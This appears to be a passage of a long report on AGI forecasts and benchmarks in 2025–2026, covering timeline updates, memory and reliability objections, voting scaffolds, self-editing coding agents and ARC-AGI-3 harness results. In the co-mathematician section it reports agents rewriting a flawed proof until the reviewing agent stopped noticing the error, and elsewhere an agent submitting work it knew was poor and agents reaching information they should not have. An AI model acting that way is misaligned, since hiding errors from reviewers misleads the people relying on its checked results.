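### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

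Ryan Greenblatt, who had built the ARC-AGI scaffold, came to see early dates for AGI as less likely that August, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he writes that he had thought 2025 might bring very fast progress, perhaps a 50% horizon of 8 hours by the summer. Companies had greatly increased reasoning training and finished several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but no very large jump had followed.

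He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. The speedup in 2025 might have been a single jump caused by o3, followed by ordinary progress. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years, which would bring the 50% horizon to two weeks around the start of 2028.

Greenblatt was forecasting when AI could do all the work of AI research and development. He cut his probability for the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. His reasoning had three stages:

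- An agent would first have to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. At 170 days a doubling, this was four years away. To get there by the start of 2028, the doubling time would have to average 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance.
- Going from there to an AI that could do all research engineering would probably take about two more years, even with AI speeding up the work.
- Automating the rest of the research would then take somewhere between 3 months and a year and a half.

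Adding these estimates together puts full automation between late 2031 and early 2033. Summing typical values for separate stages doesn't give an exact median, but the result agrees well with Greenblatt's 45% by 2033. He and Kokotajlo both used METR's data, but their forecasts differed because Greenblatt thought benchmark scores were much further from real research. He gave only a 10% to 15% chance that accelerating doublings would make progress twice as fast as he expected before the first stage was complete, and put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%. The doublings so far fitted a plain exponential well, which favours Greenblatt's view.

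One reader wondered whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model that OpenAI might have designed to be cheap. Greenblatt replied on the Redwood Research blog that most of the change in his view came from the year as a whole. He now thought that full automation before 2028 would probably need a breakthrough, because steady progress with mostly known methods wouldn't be fast enough. This weakens the strong reading of the assembly claim, at least if the assembled system is meant to do AI research.

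### A probability below 0.1%

In October, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the chance of AGI within seven years was well under 0.1%. The writer's strict definition required an AGI to learn from as few examples as a person does and to cope with situations unlike any in its training. The writer thought that language models mostly memorise, and that benchmarks hide this because their designers choose tasks that software can grade. The writer also argued that scaling was running out, citing an Epoch AI estimate that training text might be exhausted around 2028. AGI would therefore need a new approach, and the writer thought seven years was too short to turn a first idea into a working system.

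Todd had predicted a slowdown at about the same time, for some of the same reasons. The disagreement is about whether present methods can produce something like AGI before that slowdown.

Some readers thought the definition was too strict. One argued that AI could automate human work while learning less efficiently than people, because it is fast and cheap, and pointed to Waymo's driverless taxis. The writer replied that those cars drive only in selected areas and have people supporting them remotely. That reply is fair for AGI, which has to be general, but a system could replace many office workers without learning as efficiently as they do.

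Another reader pointed out that in 2018 it would have sounded absurd to predict that an obscure kind of language model would pass doctoral exams and solve new Olympiad problems within seven years, yet it happened. The writer replied that these models still weren't AGI after seven years, so even this example takes longer than the limit. The reply is a reason not to forecast AGI from a new approach by 2032 with confidence. It doesn't justify putting the probability anywhere near 0.1%, because one very fast recent case makes another hard to rule out.

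Some of the evidence is also out of date. The writer used scores below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 to argue that AI would fail a rigorous Turing test, but within a year GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2's successor.

The number has a simpler problem. The writer was a little over 95% confident that the true chance of AGI by 2032 was below 0.1%. If the chance is 10% in the remaining 5% of cases, far lower than Todd or Greenblatt would have estimated, the overall probability is at least 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, five times the writer's own limit.

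## 2025: objections from memory, learning and reliability

The trend lines of 2025 followed abilities that models already had to some degree. A forecast based on trends can easily leave out an ability that models lack altogether, because there is no line to extend. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps by adapting the tests that psychologists use on people.

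### The ten-ability score

"A Definition of AGI" defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as wide-ranging and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by statistical analysis of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
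|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread takes to bake | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flight routes and a friend's dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
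| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 12 came from handling images and sound, 7 from reasoning and 6 from mathematics. Neither model got any points for storing new memories. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so it gave no score for any model released that year.

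The total depends on how much weight each ability gets. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system could score nine points for speed while remembering nothing between sessions, and questions whether anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead changes how the ten scores are combined. Multiplying them and taking the tenth root, rather than averaging them, gives zero if any score is zero. The measure combines a range of averages, from lenient to very strict about low scores, and puts GPT-5 at about 24%. Whether 57% or 24% is the better guide depends on the job, since a translator who forgot every previous assignment could still be useful, but a project manager who did so could not.

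### Context windows as a substitute for memory

A model with a large context window can take in a whole program or a week of messages and answer as though it remembered them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strong ability to make up for a weak one. They object that relying on the context window takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and doesn't work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated material.

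The expense comes largely from rereading. Suppose each step of a job adds 1,000 words to the context, and the model rereads everything before the next step. After 100 steps it has read about 5 million words, and after 1,000 steps about 500 million, so ten times as many steps need a hundred times as much reading. Developers can avoid some of this by saving intermediate calculations, but a context window that holds 750,000 words would still be full after 750 steps.

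Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar complaint about retrieval, the kind of search that AutoGPT used to bring stored text into the prompt. Retrieval helps with facts that a model can't reliably recall from training, but they think it also hides the lack of a memory that grows with experience. They suggest a real solution might be a small added module whose weights keep changing during use.

This is a good objection to calling a frozen model an AGI. It is less convincing against an assembled system, because the tests measure what a system can do, such as recalling a shopping list or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Ordinary code that saves notes could help with both. If a system did this reliably for months, it would be odd to refuse it the points because it kept the information in a file instead of its weights. The important part of the objection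 is the testable prediction that these workarounds will fail on long jobs.

### Khoja's forecast

Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, considered how hard each gap would be to close. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) distinguishes gaps that need ordinary research and engineering from those that need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, and those that need a change as fundamental as the pretrained Transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models.

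They expected ordinary work to close nearly all the gaps. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with 88.9% for people. On a test of keeping track of one's position, the same models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did so far less often, which suggests known methods can reduce the problem.

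Khoja and Hiscott's case is weakest for intuitive physics. The best models were only slightly better than chance at telling whether the events in a video were physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott said that large improvements from ordinary engineering wouldn't surprise them, but scores close to chance are little evidence of that.

Khoja and Hiscott thought that only continual learning needed a breakthrough, and that a breakthrough like o1 might be enough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Perfect marks on the other nine abilities total 90 points, so such a model would need more than half the points for memory storage. His forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance that developers will have largely solved continual learning by the end of 2028. The comparison with o1 may be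 too optimistic, because researchers had already shown through prompting that step-by-step reasoning worked before OpenAI trained a model to do it. Khoja and Hiscott mention lasting changes to the weights as a possible method for continual learning, but they give no comparable demonstration that it works.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel expected continual learning to take longer. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he rated the models 5 out of 10 at this work, but he was more troubled that they did not improve. A human editor gets better over months by noticing what goes well, while a user can only keep rewriting a model's instructions.

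Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play, however good the notes became, because playing takes practice.

He had seen models learn within a session. If he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, it could make good suggestions for the next paragraph, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. Summaries saved only part of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it.

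Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, even with more task-specific training data. This contradicts the strong reading of the assembly claim, at least for systems meant to replace office workers. He gave even odds that AI would handle a small company's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as well as a person does by 2032.

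Ryan Greenblatt replied that the difference between people and models was one of degree. In his view, people learn at work mainly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning can do much the same. Current models are worse at judging their own work and need far more examples, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He thought ordinary further training with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's own tasks, and that nobody had yet made this easy for users. If so, an existing model plus an automatic training loop could learn this kind of job, which fits the middle reading of the assembly claim.

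Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most work. Agents were still failing to match software engineers who had only three hours for a task, which is too little time to learn much on the job. This is a fair point about 2025, but agents' inability to learn will matter more as they get better at short tasks.

A co-author of *AI 2027* gave a 50% chance that models would learn on the job by the end of 2028, arguing that automated coding would speed up AI research and could bring an advance that seemed likely in 2032 four years sooner. Until then, companies could retrain their models every week, and later every day, on records of recent work. The forecast depends on automated coding arriving first, so a delay in automated coding would probably delay continual learning too.

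### Notes, retrieval and stored skills

The assembly claim suggests leaving the weights alone and saving what a system learns somewhere else. There are three common ways to do this.

The simplest way to give a model memory is to have it write notes, which the scaffold puts into later prompts. Notes work well for facts and decisions that are easy to state briefly. But the model has to guess in advance which details will matter, and if it guesses wrong, it loses details it needs later, as Patel found with Claude Code.

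Retrieval keeps the full record and searches it when needed, so the model doesn't have to choose what to save. It fails when a useful passage doesn't resemble the present situation. Suppose a podcast host tells an assistant that its titles give too much away. The search will probably find this remark the next time the assistant writes a title, but may well miss it when the assistant chooses an opening clip, even though the same advice applies. A human editor would have understood the remark as a general preference.

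A system can also save skills as programs, as Voyager did in Minecraft. A saved program does the same thing every time, and the model doesn't have to work out the method again. However, this works only for skills that can be written as code and tested. It suits tasks like extracting dates from invoices, but not judging whether an anecdote is funny.

Patel's saxophone example applies most directly to notes, which are written instructions for a reader who has never practised. The objection is weaker for office work than for music, because a good handover document lets a new employee take over many duties. But the employee then improves with practice, whereas the models that could take notes in Epoch AI's 2026 card-game test did not improve. This result is direct evidence against notes as a replacement for learning, though a library of tested skills might do better.

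### How errors add up

An agent with a perfect memory can still ruin a long job with a single mistake. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and no mistake can be undone, a 100-step job succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a 1,000-step job with probability of about 0.004%.

Toby Ord of Oxford University applied this idea to METR's results. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

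```
chance of success = 0.5^(task length / 50% horizon)
```

In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 0.8, is therefore ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes METR measured.

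Higher reliability standards shorten the horizon much more. The 99% horizon is about a 69th of the 50% horizon, so an agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to seven minutes. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, the delay is about two years. An unreliable prototype could therefore appear years before a system that employers could leave unsupervised.

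People seemed to do better than a constant failure rate implies. They succeeded on about half of METR's tasks that were an hour and a half long. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that a mixture of stronger and weaker participants could produce the same pattern.

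In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. This would make them worse than his model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't establish that an agent becomes steadier as it works. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 240 minutes, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes (these figures are invented). The agent succeeds on 55% of one-hour tasks and 38% of two-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, the second figure would be 0.55², or 30%. The agent exceeds that even though its failure rate never changes during a task, because most of its successes on two-hour tasks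 are on the easy ones.

Running each task twice gives more information about whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two one-hour runs are as risky as one two-hour run, and in the example the chance that both succeed is 38%. If agents became steadier during a task, two fresh starts would be riskier than one long run. Zhao found no clear sign that any model in METR's data became steadier. For five leading models in an older release of the data, the risk seemed to rise during a task. In the newer release, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, so it is uncertain whether the risk rises or falls. The paper is a preprint by one person, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and then checked it.

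Forecasts of dependable agents are therefore less certain than forecasts based on 50% horizons. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss that allowed for some tasks being unusually hard or easy for their length. This shifted the 80% horizon about tenfold, enough to move a forecast by about two years at the slower pace.

### Voting on a million steps

A scaffold can also stop errors from adding up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone were reliable only up to five or six disks.

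The method has four parts:

1. The code gives each move to a separate call, which sees only the overall strategy, the previous move and the present position of the disks.
2. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.
3. The code throws away answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are more likely to be wrong.
4. It keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, and then passes that answer to the next step.

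With *k* = 3, the first three answers settle a move if they match. If one early vote goes to a different answer, the winner needs four votes to one.

Let *p* be the chance that a single answer is right. If all wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case, then:

```
chance that one step is right     = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
chance that all s steps are right = (chance that one step is right)^s
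```

With *p* = 0.99 again and *k* = 3, the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 99.99%. The chance of completing the full 20 disks is 34%, compared with practically zero without voting. Raising *k* to 4 increases it to about 99% and takes only about four calls per step. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the job, so even long jobs need few calls per step.

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, with *k* = 3. The model made roughly one error per thousand short answers, but the complete system got every move right. They concluded that current models have "just about all the raw intelligence needed" to build superintelligent systems with scaffolds.

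This is a very ambitious version of the strong reading, and the experiment does little to support it. The researchers put the strategy in the prompt and decided in advance what counted as a step, because they wanted to test whether models can carry out instructions. In many jobs, working out the steps is a large part of the work. The researchers had promising early results from a version that splits up multiplication problems by itself, but multiplication also has exact answers and a well-known method. Voting in their experiment also required identical answers. Two good paragraphs are almost never identical, so another model would have to judge whether they mean the same thing, and it could make mistakes.

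Voting also works only if a model makes different mistakes on different attempts. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running 10,000 sampled moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting. If a model gives the right answer to a step 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting with *k* = 3 reduces the chance of getting the step right to 23%, and one such step would probably ruin the million-step solution.

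Shared mistakes seem common in more realistic work. Zhao cites *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), in which Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Independent attempts would have agreed about 60% of the time. These were whole tasks, and attempts at smaller steps might share fewer mistakes. But if a model fails a task every time, voting among its attempts won't help.

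### Original ideas

Voting favours whatever answer a model gives most often, so it is a poor way to find an unusual idea. Some sceptics think language models only recombine what people have already written, which would rule out AGI by Hassabis's standard of inventing something like general relativity.

The ten-ability score hardly tests whether a system can make discoveries. It measures abilities that well-educated adults commonly have, with exercises such as listing uses for a pencil. A system could therefore score 100 without ever making a discovery, as could many people. A prototype AGI could also work without making discoveries, since few everyday tasks require an idea that is new to the world.

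Originality matters more to forecasts like *AI 2027*, in which AI eventually has to think of promising experiments. A scaffold can help by having a model propose many ideas and testing them all, as Greenblatt's did for ARC puzzles, but only where testing takes little time or money. Mathematics suits this method because a computer can check a formal proof. The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to argue that models never produce anything new, but those results are much weaker evidence about fields in which testing one idea takes months in a laboratory.

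## 2025 and 2026: assembled systems on hard tests

A scaffold is a program, and programs are quick to test, so a coding agent can try to improve the scaffold around its own model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real coding agent, so the new system tests each rewrite on a benchmark instead.

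### An agent that edits its own scaffold

The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and it stayed frozen throughout. The first agent had two crude tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or replace a file only as a whole. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. The code picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
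2. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at SWE-bench tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which makes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and another 140 if it is among the best so far.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Later agents could view part of a file and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and called the model again to choose among them. A run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 for each new agent.

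Picking the best of many agents on the same tasks makes the winner look better than it is. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the system gained 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks used in the search but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench scores also come from tasks used in the search, so they may be a little high.

Zhang and colleagues then put newer models into the first and last SWE-bench agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the first agent and 59.5% in the last. It clearly outperformed the older model, but only with the better tools. This is a strong result for scaffolds, though the starting point was very low. Two months later, SWE-bench's developers got 65% from a 100-line scaffold with no search, so much of the system's two-week run may have gone to rediscovering what programmers already knew.

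Other researchers have since changed how the search works. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had fixed the rules for choosing and keeping agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that produces the changes.

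*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) puts the cost of a search on SWE-bench at about $13,000. In its record of the best agent's history, a change to how the agent handled tests added 22 points, and three rewrites of its editing tool added 8 points altogether.

All this depends on a benchmark that a computer can score. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) tries to loosen that requirement by evolving the evaluators along with the agents, for instance a research-paper writer and its reviewers. That could extend the method to tasks without an answer key, but the writer and reviewers might also converge on papers that a human expert would reject.

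### Choosing among 29 answers

ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the coloured-grid puzzles that Greenblatt worked on, has no answer key that a solver can consult either. Several rules can fit all the examples in a puzzle and still give different answers for the new grid. On 3 February 2026, Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, described a system for this problem, which he had assembled mainly from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. It works in three stages:

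1. The models make up to 29 separate attempts. In some they reason about the grids as text, in others they look at pictures of them, and in others they write programs. If the early attempts agree, the code stops there.
2. Three further calls act as judges. Each one reads all the attempts together, including the reasoning, and picks the best two.
3. A judge's first choice gets two points and its second gets one. The code submits the two answers with the most points, since the test allows two guesses.

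Suppose 15 attempts give one answer and four give another (the numbers are invented). A majority vote would pick the first answer, but a judge might notice that all 15 attempts ignored a colour in the second example, and choose the other answer. On the public puzzles, Land got seven more correct answers with judging than with a majority vote, and the judging accounted for only 13% of the total cost.

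On puzzles that ARC Prize keeps unpublished, the system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. The best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. Some of the difference probably comes from using two companies' models, which make different mistakes, rather than from the system's code.

Asking the models to refine their answers made the results worse, because the attempts became more alike. Greenblatt's correction step had helped on the first ARC test, perhaps because his code ran each program and showed GPT-4o the output. Sometimes the judges had no right answer to choose. In one puzzle, coloured particles inside a shape like a spaceship have to move out through its nose, and all 29 attempts failed.

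The system's lead ended nine days later, when Google reported a considerably higher score for an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of its model that thinks for longer. By July, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so matching the system's performance no longer required Land's code.

### A team of agents for mathematics

Google's AI co-mathematician is a better test of the strong reading of the assembly claim because it uses commercially available models with no special training. Its agents share a file system and can message each other. A coordinator divides a project into lines of work, each with its own coordinator that can search the literature, write and run code, or call Gemini Deep Think for a proof. Other agents review the results and send back work that contains errors.

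Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, report Epoch AI's test of their system on the original FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Epoch entered the problems itself, and the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48 (48%), including three that no AI had solved before. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 19%.

Code helped the system with one of Google's own test problems, a question about geometric tilings. The system turned the main difficulty into a logic problem and had an existing program solve it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think, working alone, tried to answer by theory, which was much harder. They could run code too, but had no good way to develop and test a large program over many steps.

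The extra computing must account for some of the gain. Epoch's usual setup gives a model a Python interpreter and strictly limits how much text it can process and produce. The co-mathematician had no such limit and could work on each problem for up to 48 hours. Zheng and colleagues give no price but say the co-mathematician probably cost more than the systems Epoch had tested before. A fairer comparison would give Gemini 3.1 Pro the same budget for repeated attempts.

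Sometimes an agent that couldn't fix a mistake in a proof kept rewriting the proof until the reviewer no longer noticed the mistake. In other cases the agents never agreed, and their reasoning got worse with each round. Zheng and colleagues also found that the models were far worse than people at deciding what to do when a plan runs into unexpected trouble. This is probably the most serious of the three problems for a prototype AGI, because a general worker has to handle such trouble constantly.

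Newer models overtook this system as well. In September, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra on a corrected version of Tier 4.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 offers the best chance to compare the effect of code with that of newer models, because people have run many combinations of the two. The system has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. The score depends on how few actions it needs. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, give the formula for a single level:

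```
level score = (human actions / AI actions)²,   up to a maximum of 1.15
```

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level therefore gets 25% for that level. Later levels also count for more. In a game with six levels, the last has six times the weight of the first, so an AI that completes only the first three at human speed gets (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or 29%. So a score of 60% doesn't mean the AI finished 60% of the games.

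Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, according to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize ran every company's models in the same deliberately simple harness and kept scores from specialised harnesses off the official leaderboard.

OpenAI thought this harness understated what its models could do. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reported that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work the game out again from a list of moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories, as its own products do. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to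 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on 3 September, using games it hadn't published. Its Standard harness relied on Astra's own notes, while its Provider Adapter harness used the two features that OpenAI had recommended. These are some of the results, with the cost of each complete test:

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
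|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The well-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in each column. The adapter added 36 points at the maximum reasoning setting and 45 at the high setting. The top row, with reasoning switched off, is odd if preserved reasoning was the main benefit, because there should have been little to preserve. Much of the gain may come from how the adapter handles long histories.

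ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models, since every company's model plays under the same conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. It treats the adapter score as a separate measure of how well a model does with the features its developer built for it, and plans to publish both. OpenAI concluded from the 99.9% that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world.

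Each side chose a sensible figure for its purpose. OpenAI's is more relevant to the assembly claim, which is about complete systems. The adapter also contains nothing specific to these games, unlike the prompts Greenblatt wrote for ARC puzzles. But OpenAI's figure is a poor basis for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored in the standard harness. That comparison changes both the model and the code, so the proper one is 62.7% against 7.8%.

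On this basis, newer models raised the best plain score from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months, and better code then added 37 points, bringing the score to 99.9%. The code might have added more if the score had not been so close to the maximum.

With earlier models, code made the bigger difference. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (July 2026) reports 85.1% for Sol on the public games, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's harness. Its agents write a small program that predicts what each action will do, correct it when a prediction is wrong, and use it to plan ahead. NVIDIA later reached 100% with Claude Opus 5 in another system, AVO, although Opus 5 had scored about 30% in ARC Prize's own test. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the tests also differed in reasoning settings and other conditions.

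AVO is arguably more general than most scaffolds. NVIDIA first built it to speed up programs for its chips, and it once worked on that task for seven days, trying more than 500 approaches. For the games, NVIDIA changed only the tools and the scoring. But both tasks give the agent quick and reliable feedback.

Scores on the public games need some caution because developers can study the games while building their systems. An agent with broad access to a computer could also find information it shouldn't have. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, reports that earlier versions of his harness were vulnerable to this and that he had to fix them. ARC Prize doesn't normally check scores that people submit for their own harnesses, and it warns against reading them as evidence of progress towards AGI.

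If the scores are roughly right, scaffold code got results in July that a model with a plain harness was only approaching in September. Land's system had a similar but shorter lead. Scaffolds seem to bring results forward by weeks or months, at least on puzzles and games. That is a small shift for a forecast of AGI by 2028, unless newer models don't supply the missing ability by themselves.

ARC Prize expected this pattern, predicting in its technical report that the most general harness ideas would move behind the model's API, as step-by-step prompting did when OpenAI turned it into o1. This makes the assembly claim harder to test over time, because a product sold as one model may already contain what used to be a scaffold.

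### When extra code makes no difference

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear sign that the two products beat the simpler scaffolds METR uses to measure time horizons, even though Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a bare loop in which the model acts, gets the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, in which several model calls propose actions and others rate them.

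METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In case Claude Code needed a larger budget, METR allowed it four times as much text, but the result barely changed.

The commercial agents may have been at a disadvantage, because their developers designed them for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan to the end, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR also thought small prompt changes might have helped a little.

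GPT-4's tenfold gain on SWE-bench in 2024 probably came largely from being able to run code and open other files. METR's plain scaffolds already allow both, and the commercial products' other features apparently made little difference on METR's tasks.

Fox and colleagues at Duke University looked for the additions that still matter once an agent has those basic tools. Their harness, PRO-LONG, saves every action and resulting board of an ARC-AGI-3 game in one long file, without summarising it. The agent searches the file by writing code. They compared this setup with the same coding agent, which could still take its own notes but did not have the file.

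With GPT-5.5, the average score on the public games rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. The gain depended on the kind of game. In a game where the player steers two blocks through a maze, the agent scored 100% in all five runs with the file and averaged 34.2% without it. In games where the current board showed nearly everything the player needed to know, the agent did well with or without the file.

Scores also depended on how the agent could search the file. An agent that could only read the file scored 23.1%. Keyword search raised this to 27.2%, and running Python programs on the file raised it to 38.3%. Letting the agent write and edit notes as well added only 2.9 points. When Fox and colleagues cut the context window to about a quarter of its usual size, the agent with the file did as well as before, while the one without it got worse. A complete record is therefore most useful on jobs whose history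 doesn't fit in the context window. It also avoids the difficulty Patel had with summaries.

Running programs on a record is useful partly because it lets the agent check its own ideas. In one case, the agent wrote a simulator of the game, replayed all its earlier moves through it, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and corrected a rule it had got wrong. This is far more reliable than asking another model for its opinion, as the co-mathematician often had to do. But it works only where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A salesperson, for example, can't replay last month's calls to find out whether a different opening would have won the customer.

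Repeated attempts also raised the scores. GPT-5.5 with the file averaged 41.2% on a single run and 60.1% when only the best of five runs counted for each game. However, someone has to be able to tell which run was best, and five runs cost five times as much. Stronger models were expensive even without many repeats. Claude Fable 5, with a larger allowance of actions, scored 94.6% for $1,500, or $60 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. It would be hard to undercut the human price on a job that needs many attempts.

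Fox and colleagues also tested the file on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent and a single game can take over 10,000 actions. Each agent played five games in a row. The file made only a modest difference in the first game. After five games, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the file and 13.5% without it.

The agent improved with practice, but all five games used the same random seed, which normally means the same dungeon. It could have improved by looking up where the stairs were, without getting any better at NetHack. Giving it a new dungeon each time would show whether it had learned a skill. Epoch AI's card-game test, which used different models and a different game, found no such improvement. The results may differ because a complete, searchable record is a better memory than notes.

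## 2026: claims that AGI had arrived, and results on real work

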